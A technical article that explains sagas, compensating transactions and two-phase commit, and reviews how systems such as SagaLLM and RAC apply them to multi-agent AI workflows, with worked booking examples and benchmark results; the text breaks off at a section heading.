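# Compensating Transactions and Sagas as Rollback for Multi-Agent Workflows

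## Why do separate organisations not use one all-or-nothing transaction?

A saga splits a long piece of work into a chain of steps that take effect one at a time. Each step has a compensating action, which makes up for it if a later step fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem named the method in a 1987 database paper, and builders of business software use it where a single all-or-nothing transaction is impractical.

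A transaction is a group of operations that a system carries out completely or not at all. For example, to transfer £100 between two accounts at the same bank, the database has to subtract £100 from one balance and add it to the other. If the machine crashed between the two updates, the money would have left the first account without reaching the second, so the database treats the updates as a unit. Until it commits the transaction, the database can discard both changes and restore the old balances, which is called a rollback. Committing makes the changes permanent and visible to others, so they can no longer be rolled back. A customer who regrets the transfer then needs a second payment in the other direction, and the first payment stays on both accounts' statements.

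During the transfer, the database also locks the two balances, so any other transaction that needs them has to wait. The locks provide isolation, which means that other transactions cannot see or use a transaction's intermediate results. Without isolation, another payment could spend the £100 just before a rollback took it away. Inside one database, the wait usually lasts a few milliseconds and nobody notices.

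An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, and which carries out tasks by exchanging messages with other systems and by making tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a payment service or a database. An agent arranging a business trip might call an airline's booking service, then a hotel's, then a card processor, and might negotiate the room rate with an agent that the hotel runs. Each service commits its own work to its own database, so the effect is normally permanent there by the time the agent receives a reply. If the card processor then declines the card, the flight and the room remain booked in the traveller's name, because no single transaction covers the three calls.

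### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit runs one transaction across several databases. One program acts as coordinator, and the databases are the participants. Suppose the two accounts in the transfer belong to different banks.

1. The coordinator sends both banks a prepare message. Each bank makes its change provisionally, locks the account, and writes enough to disk to be able to finish the change or undo it, even after a crash.
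2. Each bank votes. A yes is binding: from then on the bank may neither commit nor roll back on its own initiative.
3. The coordinator decides. Two yes votes mean commit. A single no, or silence beyond a time limit, means abort. The coordinator records the decision on its own disk and sends it out.
4. Each bank carries out the decision, releases its locks and sends an acknowledgement. When both acknowledgements are in, the coordinator can close its file.

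Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, calculate that when nothing fails, the protocol takes 3N − 1 messages for N participants, not counting acknowledgements. That is 5 messages for two banks and 29 for ten. (Their count is one lower than the steps above would give, because one participant starts the vote unprompted.) The participants learn the outcome after four message delays, plus the time for disk writes. *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) compares the protocol with a saga for an online checkout that spans order, stock and payment services, and gives four time slots for the protocol and two for the saga. These figures come from a worked illustration, not a measurement, but it is not disputed that the protocol takes longer.

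A bigger problem than speed is that a bank can get stuck waiting for the coordinator's decision. Suppose Bank B votes yes and then hears nothing more. It cannot commit, because Bank A may have voted no. It cannot roll back, because the coordinator may have received two yes votes and Bank A may already have committed its half. Before voting, Bank B could have given up after a time limit, but after voting yes it no longer can. Bank B can ask Bank A, and the answer will settle the matter if Bank A has received the decision, has voted no, or has not yet voted and can still refuse. But if Bank A is waiting too, then, as Gray and Lamport point out, neither bank can know what the coordinator decided before it failed, and both are stuck until someone repairs the coordinator. Meanwhile, Bank B must keep its locks, and every other payment that touches the account must wait.

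In the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the chapter *Two-Phase Transactions* says the interval between vote and decision is meant to be very short, but outside availability problems can prolong it. The page *PREPARE TRANSACTION* adds that a transaction awaiting the decision keeps its locks, interferes with routine storage clean-up, and in extreme cases could cause the database to shut down. It recommends switching the feature off unless a transaction manager is in place to close such transactions promptly.

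Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, addresses the problem of a coordinator that stops responding. It uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as F + 1 of them are working, so with three coordinators it can tolerate the loss of one. (Ordinary two-phase commit is the case F = 0.) But Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops and never does anything incorrect. That is a reasonable assumption about one company's own servers, but a firm dealing with an unfamiliar organisation must also allow for the owner of a working machine choosing not to respond.

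### Why the protocol suits one organisation better than several

Cabrera, Copeland and colleagues at Microsoft, who adapted two-phase commit for the web, explain in *Coordinating Web Services Activities with WS-Coordination, WS-AtomicTransaction, and WS-BusinessActivity* (2004) that participants in an atomic (all-or-nothing) transaction must trust one another. All of them hold locks on changed data until the commit, so each depends on the others to respond promptly. Any of them can abort the whole transaction, so each depends on the others' good intentions. A participant that has voted also may not drop out while it waits. They conclude that an atomic transaction "should not span systems that cannot establish these forms of mutual trust".

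If a hotel votes yes on its last room for Friday and the travel agency's machine coordinating the transaction then goes down, the hotel cannot sell that room to another guest. If the room stays empty that night, the hotel loses the income for good. The protocol allows an expiry time, but Cabrera and colleagues explain that it has no effect once the prepare phase is over. The protocol also does not stop a rival that the hotel has allowed to take part from deliberately tying up every room.

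Hotels hold rooms for people who have not paid, but they set the terms, such as releasing the room at six in the evening. Under two-phase commit, another firm's computer controls when the hold ends, so the hotel gives up some control over its own rooms.

An all-or-nothing transaction becomes less available with each organisation that joins it, because every participant's system must be up at the same time. Pat Helland's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (2017, updating a 2007 paper) compares this to an airplane that needs all its engines, where an extra engine makes the airplane less available. If each system is up a fraction *a* of the time, and outages are independent, then *n* systems are all up *aⁿ* of the time. If a coordinator and four firms are each up 99% of the time, each has about 3.7 days of outage a year. All five are up together 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of the time, so the joint transaction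 is impossible for almost 18 days a year on average. With ten such systems the figure is about 35 days, and with five systems at 99.9% each it is a little under two. These figures leave out the locks that a badly timed failure can freeze at firms whose own systems are working. Separately committed steps avoid this loss of availability because the participants need not all be up at the same moment.

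Business dealings between organisations can also take too long for either side to hold locks throughout. *Web Services Business Activity*, a 2006 draft from the standards body OASIS, lists human approval, assembly, manufacturing and delivery among the things that may have to happen before a partner can reply to a request. A lock held for a few milliseconds does no harm, but a supplier that locked its stock records for days while waiting for a customer's approval would struggle to stay in business.

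### The standards for transactions between firms

In the early 2000s, software vendors tried to standardise transactions between web services, the programs that companies make available to one another over a network. They produced two protocols on a common base. One of them, WS-AtomicTransaction, is two-phase commit for web services, and it was meant for parties that trust each other. An early specification, Microsoft's *Web Services Transaction (WS-Transaction)*, confined atomic transactions to short work within limited trust domains. The final standard, OASIS's *Web Services Atomic Transaction (WS-AtomicTransaction) Version 1.2* (2009), likewise states that they commonly require a high level of trust and are short.

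For everything else there was WS-BusinessActivity. Here each action takes effect immediately and permanently, and a compensating action follows if something goes wrong later. Participants may sit in different trust domains, and OASIS lets them leave at any time without waiting for the outcome. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of a buyer that sends a purchase order to three sellers:

- Seller A cannot make an offer and reports a fault.
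- Sellers B and C each return a price and report their work as complete.
- The buyer picks B and sends it a close message. C gets a compensate message, and the buyer may owe C a handling fee.

Under two-phase commit, seller A's no would have aborted the whole purchase. The expiry time also has the opposite effect, because any participant may decide on its own to leave once that time passes, which is much closer to the hotel's six o'clock rule.

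The firms give up isolation, so outsiders can see the intermediate steps. Though tentative, these steps "become part of real-world history", as Cabrera and colleagues put it. Programmers also have to write compensating actions for each case, whereas a database would have provided rollback automatically.

### Helland's argument

Helland's *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside* (2005) explains that separate services do not share a two-phase commit because a service would have to hold locks while another decides the outcome. His *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007) rejects distributed transactions even within a single large application, although he had spent much of his career promoting platforms that provide them. In his experience, projects that rely on these transactions fail because they are too slow and fragile to be practical.

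In the 2017 version, Helland argues that a transaction has to stay inside one entity, his word for a unit such as an order or a customer with all the data that belongs to it. An entity fits on a single machine, so a transaction within it is safe. But a growing application spreads its records over more and more machines and moves entities between them, so the programmer can never count on two entities sharing a machine. A test that updates two entities in one transaction will usually pass while they share a machine, and the fault appears only when a later redeployment separates them. Entities therefore have to deal with each other by message.

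The business logic then has to handle the uncertainty that a lock used to cover. An order system sends the warehouse a request to reserve stock, and later confirms or cancels the reservation. Until then, the warehouse does not know whether it has made a sale. Helland remarks that firms have always worked like this, with deadlines, cancellation clauses and reserved resources in their contracts.

Helland's paper, subtitled "An apostate's opinion", draws on long experience but contains no measurements, and it is mostly about scale. Two small firms whose records would fit on a handful of machines do not have his scaling problem. For them, the argument against a shared transaction is about trust and locks, which he discusses only briefly.

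### Where two-phase commit survives

Two-phase commit is still used inside single organisations, and PostgreSQL supports it for use under an external transaction manager. Helland credits Tandem's version, which ran across distant sites, with excellent availability, and he praises Google's Spanner database for strongly consistent transactions at extremely large scale. But he complains that most application developers have no access to such systems. Classic two-phase commit blocks when a machine fails unless the coordinator and the participants are each fault-tolerant. An organisation can pay to make its own machines fault-tolerant, but it has no such control over its suppliers' machines.

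It is harder to tell how common two-phase commit is in everyday software. *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (2024) surveyed about fifty people who build applications from small, separately running services. To keep separate databases consistent, 42% had the application update them after a delay, 30% used atomic transactions, and 9% used both. The 30% is weak evidence about two-phase commit, since a single database can provide an atomic transaction without it, and a third of the respondents had several services managing the same tables. According to *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications*, a significant number of developers overlook the need for transactions and write their own sequences of database operations, which are often only partly correct.

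### Agents between firms

AI agents that trade with one another across organisations cannot use a single all-or-nothing transaction either. An agent cannot hold a transaction open in an airline's database while it calls the hotel. It may need minutes to work out its next step, or have to wait for a person's approval, and the counterparty (the other organisation, or its agent) has no more reason to leave its stock locked for an agent than for a travel agency. People who build agents have therefore turned to the older literature. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to compensate, cites both Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 paper and Helland's. But business software applies compensation to steps that a programmer laid out in advance, mostly with partners under contract, whereas an agent may improvise its steps with a counterparty that its owner has never dealt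 with. This raises the question of whether compensation can also work for agents that deal with each other across firms.

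## How does a saga undo work that has already been committed?

A saga leaves the committed step in place and runs a second transaction to compensate for it, much as the customer who regretted a bank transfer needed a payment in the other direction. The practice predates the term "saga". Gray (1981) compared a transaction to a contract, which can be annulled only if it was illegal, and observed that people correct a bad one through further compensating transactions, including legal redress.

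Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this into a method for databases. Their problem was the long-lived transaction, whose locks delay the shorter, more common ones. They proposed splitting it, where the work allows, into a sequence of ordinary transactions T1, T2, …, Tn. Each one commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes, so other transactions can run in between. For each step Ti, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction Ci. The database system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

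- T1, T2, …, Tn. Every step runs.
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1. The first j steps run, the next one fails, and the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order.

The last step needs no compensation, because once Tn has committed there is nothing left to fail.

The guarantee covers which transactions run, not whether the data returns to its state before T1. If a saga is rolled back after j steps, those steps did succeed, and j more transactions then ran on top of them. Popular summaries often blur this. DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, a lesson for programmers, states that either all of the transactions succeed or none of them do. The 1987 guarantee also came from a single database system, which could run both the steps and the compensations itself, whereas a program that coordinates steps at several firms can only send requests.

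### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent buying goods for its owner has to arrange a supplier order, freight, and storage at the destination.

| Step | What the agent does | Compensation | Refund | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pays the supplier a $5,000 deposit | C1: cancels the order | $4,500 | $500 |
| T2 | Books freight for $1,200 | C2: cancels the freight | $900 | $300 |
| T3 | Books storage | none, as this is the last step | | |

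The storage company is full, so T3 fails. The agent cancels the freight and then the order, so the full history is T1, T2, C2, C1. The buyer has no goods and has recovered only $5,400 of the $6,200 paid. The missing $800 is the residue, meaning what remains changed or lost after the compensating actions have run. Both firms refunded exactly what they had agreed to, so compensation can succeed without restoring the original state.

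Compensation can also leave non-financial effects. The supplier and the freight company each have a cancelled order on file, and the supplier may have turned another customer away in the meantime. arc42's *Saga pattern*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, likewise says that a saga ends either completed or compensated, and that audit records and anything others have already seen remain.

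Writing a compensation involves business decisions that a rollback doesn't. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer returning goods to a shop. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a full refund or store credit. The sale may also have triggered a restocking order and put the customer on a mailing list, and someone has to decide whether the return should reverse those too. A compensation can also do something new, as when an airline cancels a reservation and gives the seat to the first person on the waiting list.

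Sometimes it makes sense to leave a committed step in place. *Saga Pattern*, a guide from Temporal, a company whose software runs long business processes, describes opening a customer account in four steps. The first step creates the account and has no compensation, because an empty account left behind by a later failure does no harm.

The agent cancels the freight before the order because the freight booking depends on the order. If it cancelled the order first and then crashed, a truck might turn up to collect goods that the supplier had already sold to someone else. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011), a survey of the theory, describes an online bookshop that takes books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer at the same time. It then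 raises the stock count, which would make no sense if the unpacking had failed. Some published models always run compensations one at a time in reverse, some run them all at once, some reverse the forward steps but keep parallel steps parallel, as the bookshop does, and some leave the order to the programmer. The survey found no order that researchers generally prefer.

The order of the forward steps affects the loss as well. Suppose each of the three steps has a 5% chance of failing, and storage is free to cancel. With the deposit first and storage last, the expected residue per attempt is

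0.95 × 0.05 × $500 + 0.95² × 0.05 × $800 ≈ $60.

With storage first, freight second and the deposit last, the expected loss is 0.95² × 0.05 × $300 ≈ $14. An agent cannot always choose this order, since a freight company may want the supplier's order number before it accepts a booking.

### Crashes, save-points and retries

The program that coordinates a saga can crash halfway through, so it keeps a log on disk. It writes one entry when each step begins and another when the step ends, along with whatever the compensation will need, such as a booking reference. If the buyer's agent stops while booking storage, the log will have complete entries for the deposit and the freight. After a restart, the agent, or the software that runs it, can use these entries to work out which compensations to run.

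A step takes effect before the log confirms it. For example, a card processor may charge the card, and the program may crash before it receives the reply. Temporal therefore recommends registering each compensation before its step runs, so that a step that failed partway is also compensated. A compensation may then run for a step that never happened, so it must be harmless in that case. It must also be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Developers usually achieve this with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that the receiver carries it out only once.

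Backward recovery runs the compensations and abandons the saga. Forward recovery finishes the remaining steps instead, which requires a save-point, a stored copy of the program's variables and its place in the sequence. If the agent stores a save-point after booking the freight and the storage company's website then goes down for an hour, the agent can retry from the save-point, and the buyer loses nothing. A system can also combine the two. If a longer saga had a save-point after T2 and failed during T5, the system could run C4 and C3, return to the save-point, and go forward again from T3.

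A saga could do without compensations if it had a save-point before every step and every step would eventually succeed. A website outage usually ends, but a warehouse may still be full when the goods arrive. Even then, if the deal was worth making at the planned price, the buyer is better off paying up to $800 extra for storage elsewhere than cancelling, losing $800 and having no goods.

Backward recovery cannot finish if a compensation fails permanently. After T1, T2, C2 and a failed C1, the agent has cancelled the freight but not the order, which is neither of the two outcomes the saga is supposed to have. Korth and colleagues therefore require a compensating transaction to complete once the system has decided to start it. The original transaction could either commit or abort, and compensation makes it possible to reverse that choice later. Korth and colleagues see no sense in letting the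 system abort the compensation as well.

In practice, this means retrying the compensation until it succeeds. Temporal advises developers to put no overall time limit on compensations. If one keeps failing, the program should log the error, continue with the remaining compensations and alert a person. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, assume that a compensation will commit if the system retries it persistently. That assumption is fair for crashes and network failures, but it does not cover a supplier that has received the refund request and decided not to pay.

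### Steps that cannot be compensated

Some steps have no compensation worth the name. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, studied work that spans several independently run databases, with compensation and retrying as the two means of recovery. Zhang and colleagues, who build on this work, sort steps into three classes:

- A **compensatable** step is one whose effects a second transaction can undo, in business terms, after the step has committed.
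- A **retriable** step is certain to commit after a finite number of attempts. Paying money into a bank account is retriable, because accounts usually have no upper limit. Taking money out is not, because the balance may be too low.
- A **pivot** is neither. Their example is the purchase of a nonrefundable plane ticket. The buyer cannot get the money back, and repeated attempts will not help if the flight is sold out.

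The classes determine the order of the steps, with compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Until the pivot commits, every completed step has a compensation, so the saga can still undo its work. After that it can only go forward, so every remaining step must be one that will eventually succeed. A saga can therefore have at most one pivot. If it had two, the first might commit and the second fail, and the saga could then neither undo its work nor be sure of finishing.

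If the supplier makes the buyer's deposit nonrefundable, T1 becomes a pivot, and two bookings that might fail come after it. If storage is unavailable and the agent cancels, the buyer loses the $5,000 deposit and another $300 on the freight. The agent should instead book freight and storage first, pay the deposit third, and end with steps it can safely repeat, such as entering the purchase in the owner's accounts. A storage failure then costs the buyer $300. Microsoft's guidance for cloud developers uses "pivot" a little more broadly, for any point of no return, even if that step is also the last compensatable one or the first retriable one.

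Zhang and colleagues also allow a saga to have alternatives. In their travel example, the program pays for a nonrefundable flight and then tries to rent a car. If no car is available, it books a seat in a limousine. Either booking could fail, but both are less likely to fail than the car rental alone. To guarantee success, the last alternative would have to be retriable.

Whether a step is compensatable can also depend on what other people might do before the compensation runs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a $100 transfer from account a at one bank to account b at another, where neither balance may fall below zero. The withdrawal from a is compensatable because the bank can always pay the $100 back in, but the deposit into b is not, because b's owner may spend the money before the bank tries to recover it. The deposit is retriable, though, so a safe saga withdraws first and deposits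 second.

### Try-confirm-cancel

Developers can make a step easy to compensate by splitting it into a reservation and a confirmation, a pattern called try-confirm-cancel. In the try phase, each participant reserves the resources the transaction needs. The coordinator confirms all the reservations if every try succeeds, and if any try fails, it cancels the others. Colombo and Pace describe much the same pattern as a series of provisional bookings. For each booking, the program stores a confirmation on one list and a cancellation on another, then runs one of the lists when the outcome is known.

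Card payments often work this way. When a hotel authorises a guest's card, the card issuer sets the amount aside so the guest cannot spend it elsewhere, but no money moves. The hotel can later capture the authorisation, which takes the payment, or release the hold. If it does neither, the authorisation eventually expires.

Suppose the supplier accepts a $5,000 card authorisation instead of a deposit, and the freight company will hold a space for 24 hours without charge. When the storage booking fails, the agent cancels both holds, and the buyer loses nothing instead of $800. The supplier and the freight company now bear the cost of the failed deal, because the supplier kept goods off the market and the freight company kept a space empty without being paid. The $500 and $300 in the original terms paid for that risk. Firms that offer free holds normally limit how long they last.

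Try-confirm-cancel looks like two-phase commit, but a firm that grants a hold can release it at a time it chooses. The firm never gets stuck waiting for a decision, but the transaction is no longer guaranteed to be all-or-nothing. Suppose a card authorisation lasts seven days, a freight hold lasts 24 hours, and the agent has to wait for its owner's approval. The agent sends both confirmations in the 25th hour. The supplier captures the $5,000, but the freight company replies that the space has gone. The agent now has to compensate for a committed payment, which the holds were meant to prevent. It can reduce this risk by confirming the hold that expires soonest first and by leaving plenty of time before it expires.

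### What others can see in between

Except where it uses holds, a saga gives up isolation, so other transactions may act on a step's results before the saga has finished. If a later step fails, the system could abort every transaction that had read the withdrawn data, then every transaction that had read the results of those, and so on. Korth and colleagues call this cascading aborts and point out that the number of aborts can get out of control. Compensation leaves the other transactions alone, but they may have relied on something that is no longer true.

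A dirty read occurs when someone reads a value that its writer later undoes. Suppose the supplier in the example has $2,000 in its bank account.

1. The buyer's deposit arrives, and the balance rises to $7,000.
2. The supplier's payroll program reads the balance, finds it sufficient, and pays $6,000 in wages. That leaves $1,000.
3. The storage booking fails, and the buyer's agent asks for its $4,500 refund.

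The supplier cannot pay, so the compensation will keep failing until the supplier has more income. The payroll program's decision was reasonable, but it relied on money that was only provisional.

A lost update happens when one transaction overwrites another's change without taking it into account. Suppose the supplier has 100 pallets in stock and the buyer's order reserves 40. The program saves the old figure, 100, and sets the stock to 60. Another customer then buys 10 pallets, which leaves 50. When the buyer's agent cancels, a badly written compensation restores the old figure of 100, which erases the other customer's purchase from the stock record. The correct figure is 90.

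Developers have several countermeasures, and the simplest one for the stock problem is a commutative update. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order, as additions and subtractions do. A compensation that adds 40 to the current stock gives the right total regardless of how many sales came in between. In this case, it gives 50 + 40 = 90. This does not solve the payroll problem, because the bank will not allow a $4,500 withdrawal from a $1,000 balance.

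A semantic lock does help there. It is a mark on a record, such as "pending", so that other programs can see the saga has not finished. The supplier's system would mark the deposit as pending and leave it out of the balance that payroll can spend. The saga's last step or its compensation then clears the mark. Unlike a database lock, the mark lets everyone read the record, and the supplier decides how to treat it. The supplier might allow small payments against pending money, or treat the deposit as final after ten days. But somebody has to wait again, and two sagas waiting for each other's marks to clear could wait forever unless one of them has a time limit.

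A program can avoid overwriting another change by rereading the value just before it writes and stopping if it differs from the one it read earlier. If the earlier value was 60 pallets and the current value is 50, the compensation would not write 100, but it would still have to work out the right figure. The check and the write also have to happen in one local transaction, or another sale could change the value between them.

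*Saga distributed transaction pattern*, a developer's notes on the method, lists some further options. One is to move the sensitive update to a retriable step late in the saga, so that nobody sees a value that may still change. The supplier, for instance, would credit the deposit to its spending account only after the buyer had confirmed the whole deal. Another is to record the operations that arrive for each item and apply them in the right order, which helps if a cancellation arrives before the booking it cancels. A third is to choose by risk, using sagas for small requests and distributed transactions for large ones. Separate firms can rarely run a distributed transaction together, so for a large order the closest substitute is a hold.

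Only the supplier can take most of these measures. The buyer's agent can reread a freight quote before it books, but it cannot mark the supplier's money as pending or rewrite the supplier's stock program. At best, it can ask before paying how the supplier treats refundable deposits, and prefer a supplier that keeps them separate.

### When does a compensation leave no trace?

Korth and colleagues give an exact test for whether a compensation has removed all of a step's effects, including its effects on others. Let T be the step, CT its compensation, and dep(T) the transactions that read something T wrote. S is the state of the database at the start. Let X be the history of everything that ran, which is T, dep(T) and CT, and let X(S) be the state in which it leaves the database. Then X is sound if there is some history Y, containing only the transactions in dep(T), such that

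X(S) = Y(S).

The database has ended up in a state it could have reached if neither the step nor its compensation had run.

Their first theorem gives a sufficient condition for the history to be sound, which is that every operation of the dependent transactions commutes with every operation of the compensation. This is enough because one can then move the compensation back in the sequence, past the other transactions' operations, until it comes directly after the step. There the two cancel out, leaving only the other transactions.

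The stock example with the commutative update passes the test because the full history gives 100 − 40 − 10 + 40 = 90, and the sale alone gives 100 − 10 = 90. The version that restores the old figure fails because it ends at 100, which the sale alone could not produce.

Korth and colleagues illustrate a failure with an airline flight that has 95 of its 100 seats taken. The system has rejected 10 requests. Transaction T reserves the last 5 seats for a customer. A second customer asks for 3, and the system rejects the request and raises the count of rejections to 11. Then the first customer cancels.

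| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After T, the rejected request and the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If T had never run | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation freed all 5 seats, but the history is not sound, because without T the second customer would have had a booking. The theorem does not apply because the second customer's transaction reads the number of reserved seats, which the cancellation changes. Korth and colleagues still consider the outcome acceptable, and most travellers would probably agree. Ordinary commerce often does without a standard as strict as soundness.

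Korth and colleagues require a step and its compensation to leave an item exactly as it was if no other transaction has touched it in between. The buyer's saga doesn't meet this standard even if nobody else reads anything, because the buyer pays $5,000 and gets only $4,500 back. Cancellation fees are normal in business, so the strict definition excludes many cancellations that firms call successful.

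Korth and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the final state without the step and the final state after compensation need not be equal, but only related by a chosen relation R. They mostly use it to require that if a rule holds in the first state, such as a balance never being negative, it also holds in the second. A buyer could use R to require being "no more than $800 worse off, with no goods on order". This usefully makes the owner decide in advance how much residue is tolerable. However, the theorems for the weaker version still assume that a step and its compensation cancel out when nothing comes between them. A fee in the contract breaks that assumption, so someone has to check the result case by case.

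For simplicity, Korth and colleagues leave out actions that no later transaction can invert, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile. The test also depends on knowing which transactions are in dep(T). A single database can track who read what, but the buyer's agent has no such record for the supplier, which may have ordered raw materials because it had received the deposit, or for the firm that received that order.

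## How have sagas been built into systems of AI agents?

In the buyer's saga, a programmer paired each step with its compensation before the first step ran. When a language model plans the work, the steps may be unknown until the agent takes them. Some agents write a full plan and then carry it out. Others follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model chooses one tool call, reads the result, and chooses the next. If the seventh call fails, someone or something has to work out which of the first six to undo, in what order, and which tool and inputs to use for each.

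An airline's cancellation tool needs the confirmation reference that the booking tool returned, perhaps twenty calls earlier. If the model copies the wrong reference, it cancels the wrong flight. Writing the recovery code in advance is impractical because, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* points out, the developer would have to anticipate every path the agent might take.

Language models also make the lack of isolation worse, because they are slow by database standards. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking, during which the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the 14th, and no compensation is triggered because no step has failed.

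According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, common toolkits for building agents offer only limited support for managing the side effects left after a failure.

### Generating the compensations with the plan

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) keeps the structure of the 1987 saga but has a language model write the compensations. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A person settles the itinerary, and the software then takes over.

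1. A language model breaks the itinerary into five bookings and notes which depend on which.
2. For each booking, the model specifies one agent to make it, another to compensate for it, and the records both will need.
3. SagaLLM checks the generated workflow, including the compensations, and has the model revise it until it passes.
4. The agents make the bookings in order. If something fails, a coordinating agent runs the compensations in reverse.

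The dependencies form a graph in which each link means that one booking depends on another under some condition. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the return flight needs to be rechecked because its date depends on the hotel's checkout, but the Berlin hotel can stay. SagaLLM stores this graph, the bookings and the reasons for each decision outside the model's context (the limited text it can process at once), because models often lose track of earlier facts in a long task.

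Separate validation agents check the booking agents' work, for example against the budget, because Chang and Geng consider models poor judges of their own output. A failed check can trigger compensation, so a model's judgement affects both whether and how SagaLLM undoes a booking. Contrary to Temporal's advice, SagaLLM registers each compensation only after the booking passes its check, so a crash after the booking but before registration could leave no compensation on record.

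In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models working alone. They used four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark they had put together themselves. In one of them, Pat has to drive two friends from Boston airport to a wedding, where the photographs start at 3:00. In one schedule, they leave at 12:50 for a 40-minute drive, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times around the airport. SagaLLM's rule is to keep the time already travelled and multiply only the remainder:

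new journey time = 10 + 3 × (40 − 10) = 100 minutes.

Pat therefore arrives at 2:30. Of the models working alone, DeepSeek R1 sent Pat to the airport a second time, ignoring the first trip, and Claude 3.7 did not update the driving time. OpenAI's o1 also had Pat arriving at 2:30 and produced a workable schedule. Chang and Geng nonetheless write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, and fault o1 for not asking whether Pat had already passed the accident.

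The evaluation gives no success rates, and its summary table rates the systems in words such as "Rarely" and "Always". A bigger limitation is that the solution to these problems is a timetable. Cancelling an entry costs nothing and doesn't need an airline's agreement. The results are some evidence that saved records help a model replan, but they don't show whether generated compensations can undo real bookings.

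Chang and Geng also claim in the published version that agents working at the same time will produce the same result as agents working one after another, which amounts to isolation. Their earlier preprint lists isolation among the properties that SagaLLM relaxes. Neither version includes an experiment that tests isolation.

### Keeping the log outside the model

The developers of RAC object that SagaLLM relies on prompts to write the workflow code, choose each compensation and find its inputs, and that a model can get any of these wrong. They left the agent's own planning alone and put a log underneath it. Every tool call passes through an interceptor, a piece of code that makes one log entry before the call and updates it afterwards. When a call fails, RAC responds as follows:

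1. If the error looks temporary, it repeats the call, with a pause between attempts.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If the alternative fails too, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for every completed call, starting with those that depend on others.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

The summary lets the agent continue without having to handle the failure. Suppose one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and another then charges a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails, RAC restores the original flight, and the second agent can see from the summary that it should not charge the fee.

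RAC can find the compensating tool in three ways. The agent's developer can name it during setup. The maker of the original tool can name it in that tool's description under the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which software offers tools to agents. RAC's developers propose an extra field for this, so the entry for a flight-booking tool would name the cancellation tool. If neither source names a compensating tool, RAC prompts a language model to find one. The second option looks the most useful for dealings between firms, because the airline knows what cancels its bookings and would have to specify it only once. However, the field contains only the tool's name, not any fee or deadline.

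The developers used the third option in most of their tests, although they criticise SagaLLM for using it. They also ran a version with hand-written pairs on seven of the planning problems. Both versions succeeded in every run in the tables that compare them, so the results do not show whether hand-written pairs are more reliable.

RAC has two weaknesses that matter for steps with real consequences. First, if it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The developers chose this so that harmless operations, such as printing text, would not stop the agent. But a nonrefundable payment has no compensating tool either, so RAC would treat the payment as harmless too. Second, in the published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and returns an error for the user. If the buyer's agent could not cancel the freight, RAC would not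 go on to cancel the supplier's order.

### How well did RAC do?

The developers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain ReAct agent built in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. One set of tests came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

| | Airline, success | Retail, success | Telecom, success | Telecom, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
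| Plain agent | 82% | 90% | 45% | 1% |
| SagaLLM | 97% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| RAC | 97% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The benchmark also counts declining a task as a success if the agent leaves no changes behind, for example when it passes the customer to a human. SagaLLM's perfect telecom score came almost entirely from declining. RAC completed nearly all of those tasks, but it used about 75% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took nearly twice as long.

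On the planning problems, SagaLLM used far more tokens and time than RAC. The wedding problem without the traffic alert took SagaLLM 250,000 tokens and almost 11 minutes, against 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC. When something unexpected happened, SagaLLM tended to replan the whole job and compensate for work that was fine. In one test without a spending limit, it replanned ten times and used 5 million tokens before it gave up.

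In the test closest to a classic saga, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking is rigged to fail, so the agent must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. The developers attribute such drops to hallucination and say that firm conclusions need more results. They did not report this test for the version with hand-written pairs, which might have shown whether the model's choice of compensation caused the failures.

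Three runs per problem are too few to conclude much. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The reported figures also conflict in places. One table gives RAC three successes out of three on the Thanksgiving dinner problem, and another gives it one out of three with the same model. The SagaLLM results come from a repaired copy, because the original code failed when RAC's developers ran it and Chang and Geng did not reply to their message. With the stronger model, the plain agent, which has no recovery layer, went from no successes to three out of three on one problem, where a machine breaks down permanently and the agent has to abandon the job cleanly.

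### Holding effects back until the end

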